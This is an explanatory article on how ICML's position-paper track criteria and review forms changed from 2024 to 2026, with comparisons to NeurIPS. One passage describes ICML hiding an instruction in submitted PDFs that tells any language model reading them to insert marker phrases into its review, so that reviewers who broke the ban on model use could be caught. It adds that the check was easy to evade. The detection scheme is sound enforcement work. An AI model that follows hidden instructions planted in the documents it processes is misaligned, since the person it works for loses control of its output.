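# Review criteria for ICML position papers and the debate over judging arguments

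## What ICML asks of a position paper, 2024 to 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is held annually and is one of the three leading conferences in its field, along with NeurIPS and ICLR. ICML publishes accepted papers in its proceedings. Most submissions go to the main track, which is for new research results. Since 2024 ICML has also run a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about what should be done in or about machine learning, for instance that researchers should abandon a popular benchmark.

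Reviewers of position papers need different instructions from reviewers of experiments and proofs. ICML's organisers have included these instructions in three successive calls for position papers, the published invitations that state the submission requirements and review criteria. Between 2024 and 2026 the list of criteria grew from six to eight, though some of the most important changes were to only a word or two.

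### How peer review works at ICML

ICML uses double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Reviewers read the abstracts and bid on papers that interest them and that they feel qualified to review. The organisers assign papers partly based on those bids. An area chair, usually a more experienced researcher, oversees each paper. ICML tells area chairs to check that every submission has four qualified reviewers. Area chairs in the main track take problems to a senior area chair, while those in the position track go directly to the track's chairs.

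The organisers can reject a paper that breaks the rules before any reviewer sees it, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise, each reviewer fills in a review form with written comments, ratings and an overall rating, a single score that sums up the recommendation. The authors may then write an author response, also called a rebuttal. For 2026, ICML gave reviewers four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March. Reviewers and authors then had until 7 April to exchange views in three rounds (rebuttal, reviewer's follow-up, authors' follow-up), with a limit of 5,000 characters on each. Reviewers and area chairs also discuss the paper where the authors can't see it. The area chair writes a meta-review that draws the reviews together, and in 2026 the authors were due to learn the decision on 30 April.

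Position papers go through the same stages as main-track papers, with a few exceptions. ICML normally requires one author of each main-track submission to be nominated as a reviewer, but it doesn't require this for position papers. In 2026, ICML let some main-track reviewers use large language models to help them understand papers and polish reviews, but it didn't allow this in the position track.

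### Why ICML created the track

In *ICML 2024*, program chairs Kolter, Heller and colleagues announced the position paper track. They wrote that machine learning had grown and that many of its most important discussions were happening outside traditional technical papers. They wanted to encourage those discussions, and "respectful exchanges of views", within the conference.

ICML's main track was poorly suited to position papers. Its 2024 call required original research with novel results, which reviewers would judge on how far the paper had objectively established them, on their potential impact, or on both. An argument that the field has its priorities wrong may contain no such result. Under the *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023), submissions to the new track would instead succeed or fail primarily on whether they offered "a compelling perspective that warrants greater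 exposure" in the machine learning community. Kiri Wagstaff, the track's first chair, had used machine learning for space exploration at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and had published "Machine Learning that Matters" at ICML in 2012.

Main-track reviewers judge whether the authors have established something, while position-track reviewers judge whether the community ought to hear a case, even if they think it is mistaken. The position track was not meant to be an easier route into the proceedings. Wagstaff's announcement held position papers to ICML's usual expectations for scholarship, including citation and the use of evidence and reasoning, and ICML expected similar acceptance rates in the two tracks, according to the main call. NeurIPS started its own position paper track in 2025, and Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, presented it as following ICML's.

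### The six criteria of January 2024

The first call went out on 20 December 2023 with the general test and a list of example topics. Wagstaff posted the itemised criteria on 10 January 2024, about three weeks before the 1 February submission deadline.

The first criterion, position, requires the paper to take a clear stand on a machine learning topic. Wagstaff's examples included an argument for or against a research priority, a call to action, a value statement and a complaint about ICML's own procedures. A paper that reports new research without arguing for a position belongs in the main track.

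Under the support criterion, a position should have clear reasoning behind it, and evidence "where appropriate". Reviewers have considerable discretion over when evidence is appropriate. Most position papers make both factual claims and claims about what people should do. If a paper says that most authors omit error bars from their graphs, a reviewer can reasonably ask for a count, but a count would not settle whether authors should include them, so the reviewer has to assess the reasoning for that claim.

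To meet the significance criterion in 2024, a paper had to demonstrate that its topic was important "in terms of scope, impact, timeliness, risks, benefits, etc." Timeliness is one of several ways to be significant and has never been a separate criterion, so a paper about a thirty-year-old problem can qualify on scope or risks. However, the call describes the track's goal as discussion of "timely topics", so a reviewer who gives timeliness extra weight has some basis in the call for doing so. The paper itself has to demonstrate the topic's importance, even if the reviewer already cares about the subject.

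Discussion potential means that the paper is likely to start constructive, useful discussion at ICML. Under this criterion, the 2024 criteria state that the reviewer need not agree with the position. Communication quality covers organisation and clear writing. Context requires the paper to discuss and cite relevant literature and events, which makes sense because an argument in this track may depend on a new law or a public controversy.

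None of the six criteria requires the position to be new, whereas the main track required novelty for acceptance. A position paper could in principle qualify with a familiar view if the authors argued it well enough to deserve wider attention.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criteria | Six | Seven | Eight |
| New criterion | – | Alternative views | Call to action |
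| Where the paper must state its position | Anywhere, if clear | Title, abstract and introduction | Title; abstract and introduction as advice |
| Opposing positions | No separate criterion | Mandatory section; "viable" opponents | Mandatory section; "credible" opponents |
| Object of significance and discussion potential | The topic | The topic | The position |
| What needs evidence and reasoning | "claims" | "claims" | "all claims" |
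| Further test of the position | – | – | "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives" |

Wagstaff chaired the track again in 2025, now with Jerry Zhu. Wagstaff (2024), in *ICML 2025 Call for Position Papers (due Jan. 30, 2025)*, announced the call on 7 December 2024, earlier than the previous year's, and linked to the full requirements. The largest addition was a mandatory section titled "Alternative Views", in which every paper had to describe and answer at least one viable position opposed to its own. A strawman, meaning a weak version of the opposing view that is easy to refute, did not count. Two days before the deadline, the organisers clarified that the section had to be in the main body, not an appendix. Given the eight-page limit, this left authors less room for their own argument.

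The other new requirements in 2025 concerned where a paper states its position. The title had to begin with "Position:" and state the view, the abstract had to identify the paper as a position paper and summarise the view, and the introduction had to state it in bold. The organisers illustrated the title rule with invented examples. "Position: Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" passes, but "Position: Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" fails because it names a subject without taking a stand on it. These rules make reviewers less likely to assess different claims, because they can all find the same sentence in bold.

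The call also changed its examples of what counts as a position. An argument about a research direction still qualified, but the organisers now said that a particular algorithm or solution did not. They added policy proposals to the examples and removed concerns about ICML's own procedures. The statement that agreement is unnecessary, which in 2024 appeared under discussion potential, now also appeared in the general test for the track.

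For 2026, ICML turned its rules for the abstract and introduction into "helpful tips" but kept the title rule and the mandatory section on alternative views. The new eighth criterion, call to action, requires the paper to identify plausible steps towards its aims, so that by the end the reader knows who should do what. ICML encourages a separate section for this but does not require one.

In 2024 and 2025, a call to action was one example of a position, alongside value statements and recommendations, so a paper could defend a value without calling for action. Under the criterion added in 2026, the same paper would also have to say what follows from the value in practice, and for whom. This probably favours authors who propose reforms over authors who mainly want to show that something is wrong, though a critic can often meet the criterion with modest proposals.

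### Small changes of wording in 2026

In 2026, the wording of two criteria, significance and discussion potential, changed from "topic" to "position", which changes what authors have to show. Suppose authors argue that ICML should require papers to report the electricity used to train their models. Under the 2024 and 2025 wording, they could establish significance by showing that machine learning uses a large and growing amount of energy. Under the 2026 wording, they have to show that the reporting rule is important, perhaps because it would alter what people choose to train. For discussion potential, it used to be enough that people would argue about energy, but now the proposal itself has to be likely to prompt debate.

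The newer wording makes it harder for a weak thesis to seem important just because its subject is fashionable. But it also makes it harder for reviewers to set agreement aside, which the organisers still instruct them to do. A reviewer who thinks the reporting rule would achieve nothing can still grant that energy use is an important topic, but will find it much harder to call the rule itself important.

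The 2026 call also says that a position must be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives" to be a proper scientific contribution. The first condition excludes views that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that machine learning should benefit people. It is the closest the track has come to requiring novelty, though an old view can still be non-obvious. A position is falsifiable if some possible finding could show it to be wrong, which is an awkward requirement for a normative claim (a claim about what ought to be done). The third condition restates the requirement behind the alternative views section.

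All three conditions appear in the call's introduction, but only the third corresponds to one of the eight numbered criteria. A reviewer could therefore work through the list without asking whether the position is obvious or whether anything could falsify it.

The rules on evidence have a similar gap between the introductory text and the numbered criterion. The introductory text expected evidence and reasoning "to support claims" in 2024 and 2025, and to support "all claims" in 2026. Under the numbered criterion, which stayed the same in all three years, a paper should support its position with clear reasoning, and with evidence where appropriate. Read strictly, the introduction makes any unsupported aside a defect, while under the numbered criterion the aside may not matter if the position doesn't depend on it. The 2026 wording brings the track closer to the main track, where ICML that year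 required all claims to be supported by reproducible experiments, sound theoretical analysis or both. Position papers may still support a claim with other kinds of reasoning.

The organisers now explicitly discourage, but do not prohibit, technical papers with a minor persuasive element and nontechnical papers that promote unsupported opinion. The call's example of the first kind is "everyone should use my new and better learning algorithm". The organisers do not treat this as a real position, even though it says what should be done.

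The organisers have published few reasons for these revisions. The 2025 call introduces the alternative views section without explaining why it was needed. The program chairs did explain other new rules for 2026. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, argues against "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of submissions that vary a single theme, but does not discuss the criteria for position papers. The closest thing to a rationale appears in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, also by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues. It reports that Dale Schuurmans and Zhu, who chaired the track in 2026, each read all the papers nominated by area chairs and arrived at nearly identical rankings. They thought the two best papers exemplified the track's ideals by framing important but neglected issues, giving clear evidence for their main claims, considering alternatives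 carefully and developing practical calls to action. This matches the revised criteria fairly closely, but the criteria ask for evidence for "all claims", a stricter standard than "main claims", and do not mention whether an issue has been neglected.

### AI safety and the example topics

Each call lists possible topics. The 2024 list included the concerns of "the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of task). The 2025 and 2026 lists do not mention AI safety, but they include the regulation of machine learning and the ethics of research and deployment, which could cover some of the same concerns.

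Papers on safety are still eligible, because all three lists are open-ended, and topics in the 2025 call are "very much not limited to" its examples. Such papers have also continued to do well. "Position: AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work" was among the position papers that ICML selected for oral presentation in 2025, according to dblp's bibliographic listing, *42nd ICML 2025* (2025). In the outstanding position paper of 2026, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values that people intend, are unintentionally building tools for censors. That award shows that a paper on an unlisted subject can win the track's highest honor, but two successes cannot show whether authors now submit fewer papers on safety than they would if the subject were listed.

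## How reviewers fill in the form and reach a score

In 2026, ICML asked reviewers of position papers to fill in a form with three yes-or-no answers, written comments, five ratings from 1 to 4 and an overall rating from 1 to 6. After the authors had replied, it also asked reviewers to justify their final recommendation in writing. ICML gives no formula for deriving the overall rating from the other five. In 2024 it described what each overall score meant for a position paper, but by 2026 it gave only labels such as "Accept" and "Reject".

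### Three checks before the review

The first question is whether the paper clearly states a position on a machine learning topic. Reviewers should answer No if the paper describes new research without advocating anything. ICML's examples for this question still include a value statement, so a paper can get a Yes without proposing any action.

The second question is whether a reader could understand the position from the title alone.

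For the third, the reviewer confirms that the paper has an "Alternative Views" section in its main body. The location matters because ICML expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices.

The 2026 form specifies no consequence for answering No, so its wording allows a reviewer to answer No to the title question and still recommend acceptance. In 2024, a paper that advocated no position was supposed to get the lowest overall score. In 2026, ICML only tells reviewers to note the missing position in their comments and suggest improvements.

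### Comments, and the rule about agreement

Reviewers next summarise the paper and the position it advocates, without criticism and in terms the authors would not dispute. They then assess the paper's strengths and weaknesses. ICML suggests they consider whether the position is well supported, whether the topic matters to the ICML community, whether the paper is likely to inspire discussion, whether the argument is clear, and whether the authors cite related work and events appropriately.

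The form then has an instruction in brackets: "Do not comment on whether you agree with the paper's position." This instruction, which was already on the 2024 form, follows from the track's general test of whether a position deserves a wider hearing. If reviewers voted for the views they shared, unpopular positions would have little chance, even though ICML says it welcomes controversial topics.

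Suppose a paper argues that conferences should stop accepting research on face recognition. A reviewer is allowed to write that the authors document harms from police use but never show that conference papers contribute to them, because that comment is about how well the argument is supported. The reviewer is not allowed to write that face recognition research ought to continue. A comment that the authors ignore uses such as finding missing children is harder to classify, because it identifies a real gap in the argument but may also be the reviewer's whole reason for disagreeing.

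In practice, the rule restricts how reviewers phrase objections more than which objections they can take into account. It probably prevents some lazy rejections, because a reviewer has to find a fault in the paper and describe it. But an area chair can't easily tell whether a reviewer gave a low rating for support simply because they disliked the conclusion, since reviewers aren't supposed to say so.

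### The five ratings

Reviewers then rate support, significance, discussion potential, argument clarity and related work, each as excellent (4), good (3), fair (2) or poor (1). The last two correspond to the call's criteria of communication quality and context. In 2024, reviewers used the same scale to rate "whether" a paper supported its position or showed that its topic was important. ICML changed the wording to "how well" for 2026, which suits a graded scale better.

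Main-track reviewers use the same four grades for soundness, presentation, significance and originality. The table shows how these correspond to ICML's eight criteria for position papers.

| Criterion in the 2026 call | On the 2026 position form | Nearest main-track rating |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Two yes-or-no checks | None |
| Support | Rated 1–4 | Soundness |
| Significance | Rated 1–4 | Significance |
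| Discussion potential | Rated 1–4 | None |
| Alternative views | One yes-or-no check | None |
| Call to action | No question | None |
| Communication quality | Rated 1–4, as argument clarity | Presentation |
| Context | Rated 1–4, as related work | Presentation |

The main track's soundness rating covers technical claims, methods and whether the evidence supports the paper's central claims. The position track's support rating is looser, because a position can rest on reasoning where evidence would not be appropriate. Both tracks rate significance, but main-track reviewers rate the paper's contribution to its research area, while position reviewers rate how well the paper shows that its position is important. The position track has no equivalent of the main track's originality rating.

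The main-track form rates clear writing and the treatment of earlier work together, as presentation, while the position form rates them separately. ICML doesn't tell reviewers to average the ratings, but a reviewer who did would give them two-fifths of the weight in a position paper, compared with a quarter in a main-track paper. That seems backwards for a track that is supposed to judge whether a position is compelling.

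ICML also tells main-track reviewers that ratings of "fair" and "poor" both mean the paper falls short of the standard, and that they must justify either one in their comments. It gives position-paper reviewers no such instruction, so one might use "fair" for a failing paper and another for a passable one.

### From questions to final justification

After the ratings, reviewers list questions for the authors, ideally only those whose answers could change their opinion, clear up a confusion or address a critical limitation. They can also flag a paper for ethics review, for example over discrimination or possible harm to human rights. A reviewer who finds a position morally objectionable might use the flag to express disagreement. Area chairs sort through the flags first, and ICML lets them dismiss concerns that are only loosely connected to the paper.

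Reviewers then choose the overall rating:

- 6: strong accept
- 5: accept
- 4: borderline accept
- 3: borderline reject
- 2: reject
- 1: strong reject

ICML asks reviewers to use the two borderline scores sparingly. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain). These levels describe how well the reviewer understood the paper, knew the related work and checked the details, but not how sure they are that the community ought to hear the argument, which may be the less certain judgement.

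The final justification was new in 2026. Reviewers write it after reading the author response, and it is the only place where they have to explain how they weighed strengths and weaknesses across the different dimensions to reach a single recommendation. They also say whether the response resolved their main concerns, and whether it changed or reinforced their evaluation. Authors can read the final justification.

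### The ban on language models

Under ICML's Policy A, position reviewers may not use large language models at any stage of reviewing. The only exception is inadvertent use through tools that are not traditionally based on language models, such as web search and spelling checkers. Some main-track reviewers worked under the more permissive Policy B, which let them ask a model to explain background concepts, find related work or polish a finished review, but not to summarize the paper, list its weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. Area chairs may not use generative AI in their work at all.

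In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using generative AI because submissions are confidential and must not be passed to outside services, and because automatically produced reviews would damage the conference's credibility. Before the 2026 conference, the program chairs and the position paper chairs agreed that reviewers should not delegate evaluating papers or writing reviews to a model, but were open to reviewers using one to understand papers and polish text. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues then surveyed past reviewers, as they report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025). In the survey that tested a complete ban, 74 of the 500 people contacted replied. About 40% strongly preferred the ban as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. The organisers concluded that a uniform ban was probably the wrong approach.

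The organisers imposed a uniform ban for the position track anyway, and they do not explain why in their account of the policy. One possible reason is that understanding a paper is harder to separate from judging it in this track. If a model explains a theorem's notation, the reviewer still has to check the proof, but explaining what an argument assumes is already part of assessing it.

At the end of the form, reviewers of position papers affirm that they have followed Policy A and understand that a breach can lead to desk rejection of their own submissions. To enforce the policy in 2026, the organisers hid an instruction in each submitted PDF that told any language model reading it to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The phrases could identify reviewers who pasted the file into a model and copied out the result. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026)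 reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the check caught 795 reviews by 506 people bound by Policy A, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. ICML removed those reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers whose nominated reviewers had broken the rule. The organisers published no separate figures for the position track. They acknowledged that the check was easy to get around and may have caught only the most careless cases, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

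### The overall scale in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the overall scale for position papers ran from 1 to 10, and ICML described each score in terms of the argument, the issue or both.

| Score | Label | Quality of the argument | Nature of the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Award quality | Outstanding, exceptionally clear | Timely and urgent; affects wider society as well as ICML |
| 9 | Very strong accept | Very compelling | Important, not yet widely discussed; affects all of ICML |
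| 8 | Strong accept | Strong | Important, not yet widely discussed; matters to a sub-area |
| 7 | Accept | Solid | Important, already discussed but unresolved; matters to at least one sub-area |
| 6 | Weak accept | Solid | Moderately important; relevant to at least one sub-area |
| 5 | Borderline accept | Has faults such as unclear reasoning or limited support, but merits outweigh them | Not described |
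| 4 | Borderline reject | Has the same kinds of fault, and they outweigh the merits | Not described |
| 3 | Reject | Weakly stated position, flaws or inadequate support | Or an issue of limited scope |
| 2 | Strong reject | Poor writing or several flawed arguments | Or a trivial issue |
| 1 | Very strong reject | No position | Not described |

Scores of 6 and 7 both required a solid argument and differed only in how important the issue was. Scores of 8 and 9 required a stronger argument and an issue that people had not yet discussed widely, and for a 9 the issue also had to affect the whole ICML community. Unclear reasoning or limited support put a paper at 5 or 4, and inadequate support put it at 3, however important its subject.

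The score descriptions included a kind of novelty that the six criteria did not mention. A brilliant argument about a problem that researchers had debated for thirty years fitted the description of a 7 better than that of an 8 or 9. A 7 was still a recommendation to accept, so this probably affected the ranking of good papers more than which papers were accepted.

*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) reports that ICML's position reviewers used a scale from 1 to 5 in 2025. The wording of their review form does not appear to be public. ICML's reviewer instructions for that year contain only the main-track form, which offered five recommendations: strong accept, accept, weak accept, weak reject and reject. The position form may have used the same labels. The closest published guide to what position reviewers had to consider is the list of seven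 criteria in ICML's 2025 call, but it is unclear which criteria were rated separately.

The same score can therefore mean different things in different years. A 5 from a position paper reviewer was a borderline acceptance in 2024, the top of the scale in 2025 and a plain acceptance in 2026. Six of the ten possible scores favoured acceptance in 2024, compared with three of six in 2026.

ICML's 2026 main-track form still explains in words what each overall score means. A 5, for example, is for sound technical work that has a large effect on one part of AI or a somewhat smaller effect on several. Position reviewers could consult those descriptions, but their references to evaluation, resources and reproducibility would not help much with judging an argument about, say, copyright.

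### What the 2026 form leaves unscored

The form has no rating for three things that ICML asks of authors in the 2026 call. One is the call to action. Above the form, ICML prints its advice about including one, but the form has no question about whether the paper identifies plausible steps or who should take them.

The form also has no question about whether the position is falsifiable or non-obvious, though the call's introduction requires both.

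The third is the quality of the alternative views. The yes-or-no check specifies credible opponents, so a reviewer could answer No to a section full of strawmen. But a section that raises a serious objection and answers it badly gets the same Yes as one that answers it well. ICML's suggested questions for the written comments don't mention opposing views either.

An unanswered objection weakens the support for a position, and an unfalsifiable claim might too. A missing call to action is harder to assign to a criterion, though a reviewer might consider a proposal less significant if nobody can carry it out. ICML doesn't say which rating should reflect these faults, so one reviewer may lower the support rating, another may lower only the overall score, and a third may mention the problem without deducting anything.

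### An invented example

Imagine a paper arguing that ICML should require authors to archive their code for ten years. Two reviewers give it these ratings:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 2 | 4 |
| Significance | 4 | 2 |
| Discussion potential | 4 | 2 |
| Argument clarity | 3 | 4 |
| Related work | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Reviewer A takes the paper to be about whether anyone can check published results. A thinks this issue is important but poorly argued, because the paper gives little evidence that lost code is a major cause of the problem. Reviewer B takes the paper to be about storage. B thinks the paper argues well that links to code stop working and that archives are cheap, but considers the issue minor because B doubts that many people want to run ten-year-old programs.

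Under the 2024 descriptions, A could not easily go above 5, because a 6 required a solid argument. A would probably choose 4 or 5, or 3 if the support seemed inadequate rather than just limited. B would probably choose 6, for a solid argument about an issue of moderate importance. B could also justify a 3 by deciding that the issue was too limited in scope, but could not easily give a 2, which would mean calling the issue trivial after rating its significance as fair. The descriptions leave some room for judgement, but on the most natural reading B scores the paper higher than A.

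On the 2026 form, reviewer A could choose 2 because the argument fails, or 5 because the community needs to discuss the issue. Reviewer B could choose 5 because the argument succeeds, or 2 because it hardly matters. All four choices would follow the instructions. The track's general test doesn't settle which score to choose either, since A doubts that the case is compelling and B doubts that it needs wider attention.

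Averaging the scores doesn't settle the choice between A and B either, because the result depends on how the criteria are weighted. If support counts double, A's average falls to 3.0 and B's rises to 3.3. If significance counts double instead, A averages 3.3 and B averages 3.0. If clarity and related work are left out, A averages 3.3 and B averages 2.7, so the original tie depends on B's high marks for those two criteria.

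The area chair would have to resolve this from the written reviews. ICML tells area chairs to base their recommendations on the content of reviews and not just on average scores, and in 2025 it told authors much the same. But for acceptance criteria, it refers area chairs to the descriptions of the overall recommendation, which exist only on the main-track form. It also says that, as a general standard, papers should be accepted if they are technically sound, well written, not redundant with earlier research and useful to at least some of the ICML community. By that standard, the paper as B reads it would probably be accepted, because even a minor improvement in archiving is useful to someone. It would do worse on the position track's own test, since B sees little reason for the wider community to hear the argument.

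## What reviewers, authors and organisers found hard to judge

The two reviewers of the code-archiving paper are invented, and evidence about real reviewers of ICML position papers is thin. Since 2025, ICML has published the reviews and author responses for accepted papers, and for rejected papers whose authors opt in. Each record shows only how one paper fared, and the track's organisers have published little about what reviewers struggled with. Signed accounts are also scarce. Yang and colleagues discuss why position papers are hard to review at both ICML and NeurIPS, and a researcher whose ICML position paper won an award has given an interview about reviewing in general.

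The fullest record comes from NeurIPS, whose organisers adopted ICML's 2025 criteria almost word for word and then wrote several frank posts about what had gone wrong. Their experience may not apply entirely to ICML, since 2025 was the first year of the NeurIPS track and the second of ICML's.

### Position paper or technical paper?

NeurIPS received 657 position papers in 2025, and the track's chairs desk-rejected 140 of them (21%). *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) explains that the chairs rejected papers with arguments they had trouble understanding, formatting errors or titles that did not convey the argument. They also rejected what they called "semi-technical papers", which urged the community to use the authors' own method on a broad range of problems and offered benchmark results as evidence. The update does not report how many of the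 140 were semi-technical.

The chairs excluded such papers because their scope was narrow and because they raised questions that technical reviewers could answer better. Reviewers can use the second reason to judge a submission. If a paper introduces a new training algorithm and argues that everyone should switch to it, the claim depends mostly on whether the algorithm trains better models, which the main track is meant to check. If a paper argues that researchers should stop comparing training algorithms on small models, experiments help, but a reviewer also has to consider what the comparisons are for and who could afford larger ones.

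Many papers fall somewhere between these. The ICML 2025 position papers that Yang and colleagues list include "Constants are critical in regret bounds for reinforcement learning", which is about mathematical guarantees on how much an algorithm loses while it learns. The subject is very technical, but the title makes a claim about what theorists should pay attention to. "The future of Bayesian prediction is prior-fitted", also on the list, backs one family of prediction methods, which puts it closer to ICML's line between a research direction and a particular algorithm.

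The NeurIPS chairs found some of these decisions hard too. People screened every submission without AI, sometimes with three chairs and assistant chairs reading the same paper, and checked every desk rejection a second time. Engelhardt and Gorman apologised for giving authors only a few notes of explanation. The chairs then wrote to authors individually and upheld most of the rejections, but sent a few papers to review after "(pretty intense) internal debate". They called the criteria "more subjective than the community is used to" and said they were considering a public appeals process.

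When it announced its plans for the track's second year, NeurIPS (2026) acknowledged that many people had perceived a bias against technical topics. The chairs attributed this partly to submissions that belonged in the main track and partly to a reviewing pool that may have been skewed towards certain kinds of expertise. But in its account of the previous year's decisions, NeurIPS (2025) also said that some excellent papers were not selected because they needed specialised knowledge that might limit wider engagement, or because they concentrated on methods and implementation. Some of the tilt against technical work was therefore a deliberate choice by the organisers, and different reviewers would not have removed that part.

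For 2026, NeurIPS changed its reviewer pool and its stated aim. It planned to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with its other tracks, and it called for experts from "a diverse range of disciplines" to serve as area chairs (NeurIPS, 2026). In the new call for papers, it welcomes topics that interest only a specialised group. The chairs' examples of suitable positions include "Bayesian learning is crucial for LLMs" and "Virtual cell models must predict more than gene expression".

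NeurIPS also asks authors to explain, in at most 250 words, why their paper belongs in the position track. It may reject a paper that clearly meets another track's criteria, and authors cannot switch tracks after submitting. These rules should help with papers that are really advertisements for a method. They are less helpful for the Bayesian example, because the same title could belong to a broad argument about how language models should handle uncertainty or to a sales pitch for the authors' own software, and a reviewer would have to read the paper to find out which. ICML does not ask for such a statement in its 2026 call, so its reviewers have to decide from the paper alone whether the persuasive element is too minor.

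### Likely discussion or good argument?

In 2025, 496 papers remained in the NeurIPS position paper track after desk rejections and withdrawals, and the organisers accepted 40 of them, about 8%. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At that rate, the position paper track would have accepted about 120.

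Some of the rejected papers had high scores. NeurIPS explained that it wanted to give each accepted author more attention, with new presentation formats and communication advice, so that the papers could serve as "a springboard for public discussion". Community members objected that such a small selection was exclusive and limited the range of views. The chairs stood by their decision for 2025 but recommended that future tracks have the resources to accept more papers.

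A well-reviewed paper could thus lose its place to one that promised a better public conversation. The criteria allowed this, because discussion potential was one of the seven. But to judge discussion potential, a reviewer has to predict how other people will behave, whereas they can check whether a premise supports a conclusion by reading the paper. Discussion potential is also a poor guide to quality. A sloppy paper calling for a ban on downloadable models might draw many people who want to correct its mistakes, while a careful paper on error bars might persuade everybody and leave little to discuss.

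There is still a case for considering discussion. The tracks exist to bring neglected questions before the community, and a reviewer who judged only the reasoning might prefer a rigorous argument about something trivial to a rougher one about something important. Reviewers may already tend to do this. Yang and colleagues point out that an experiment can settle a claim that a benchmark is flawed, but a claim that the field should prioritise some subject requires a judgement about the long-run course of research, which is harder to defend in a written review. They suspect that busy reviewers therefore favour testable claims and that authors learn to supply them, but they did not test this explanation against what reviewers wrote.

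NeurIPS rewrote its criteria for 2026 to put more emphasis on how well authors argue, "not just the likelihood" of discussion. Authors must now also argue that their topic is of contemporary interest. The table compares the two NeurIPS calls with ICML's.

| | NeurIPS 2025 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test | A compelling position that warrants greater exposure | A novel and rigorous contribution to a debate of contemporary interest | A compelling position that warrants greater exposure |
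| Reviewer need not agree | Stated in the call | Not stated in the call | Stated in the call |
| Novelty | Not a criterion | Required | Not a numbered criterion, but the position must be non-obvious |
| Section on opposing views | Optional | Optional, but encouraged | Mandatory |
| Authors' reply to reviews | Survey only | One-week discussion | Three rounds, two of them for authors |

The 2026 NeurIPS call accepts reasoning, experiments, literature syntheses and methods from other disciplines as support. Claims about machine learning systems must rest on appropriate technical research, and the urgency of a position does not excuse a weak argument for it. This gives reviewers a clearer basis for rejecting a fashionable but careless paper. The call no longer tells reviewers that they need not agree with a paper, though it says the track aims for pluralism. The omission could matter because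 a reviewer who thinks a conclusion is wrong may easily conclude that the argument is not rigorous.

Yang and colleagues think "novelty, rigor, and significance", the general standards in the 2026 NeurIPS call, are still too vague. Rigour is easy to recognise when a paper criticises an existing practice, because the reviewer can ask whether the criticism holds. It is much less clear what rigour means when a paper proposes that the field adopt something new. ICML's list is more detailed, but its support criterion is also unclear for such proposals.

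They propose separate criteria for two kinds of paper. For a paper that proposes reforming an existing practice, reviewers would ask whether the critique holds, whether anyone could act on the alternative, and whether the authors have quantified what is at stake. For a paper that proposes a new direction or makes a prediction, they would ask whether the idea is specific enough to pursue, whether it is already mainstream, and what evidence would confirm or undermine it. Reviewers would also report which set they used.

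This would probably make reviews easier to compare. But many position papers do both, as Yang and colleagues concede when discussing objections to their proposal. A paper might argue that a benchmark is no longer useful and that researchers should measure something else instead. If one reviewer judged the criticism and another judged the replacement, a paper with a sound criticism and a half-formed replacement would get very different scores. It would be better to let each reviewer apply both sets of criteria to the relevant parts of the paper.

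### How much to ask of opposing views

NeurIPS borrowed ICML's criteria with one substantial change. It dropped ICML's new requirement for a section on alternative views. In 2025 its call asked for this section only "if appropriate", and it told reviewers to consider opposing views only "if relevant". For 2026 it encourages authors to consider how people who disagree might respond, but still does not require them to.

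Neither conference has explained its choice in detail. The best reason for ICML's rule is probably that reviewers often don't know the debate. A computer vision specialist reviewing a paper on copyright may not know what its opponents would say, and without a section on opposing views could mistake a one-sided case for a conclusive one. The section also gives reviewers who disagree with the paper a legitimate way to be useful. ICML forbids the comment "I think this is wrong", but reviewers can say that the paper misdescribes the opposing view or leaves out its best argument.

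One argument for the NeurIPS rule is that a good writer may answer objections where they arise, as philosophers often do, and gain nothing from collecting them under a heading. The 2026 call invites work from many disciplines, which makes a fixed layout harder to justify. A compulsory section can also encourage authors to find an opponent for the sake of having one. Suppose a paper argues that outside auditors should inspect AI systems. Its authors could satisfy a hurried reviewer by answering people who oppose all inspection, without mentioning those who think a company's own staff would do it better because they know the system. The second objection is more serious, but a reviewer has to know about it to notice that it is missing.

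ICML's rule seems the better one for a conference where most reviewers are not used to judging arguments. It takes up some space, but if authors can find no credible opponent, their position may well be too obvious to publish. However, the rule ensures only that reviewers have something to assess, and does not help them assess it. Yang and colleagues, for example, want the tracks to solicit more work that sets new directions, and they address the objection that critique has to come first. They accept this "in part" and reply that new directions may not follow without encouragement. One reviewer might admire the concession, while another might think it concedes most of the argument.

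### Whether authors may answer

Reviewers who misjudge any of these things can still change their minds if authors get to reply. ICML allows replies, but in 2025 the NeurIPS position paper track did not, while the other NeurIPS tracks kept the usual rebuttals.

The organisers explained why the track had no rebuttals in NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025). They wrote that rebuttals mostly clear up misunderstandings about experimental details, and that position-track reviewers were not evaluating experiments. They wanted debate about a paper's substance to happen in public, on OpenReview or wherever the authors chose, instead of in private exchanges with reviewers. Authors could raise concerns about the integrity or quality of their reviews in a private survey.

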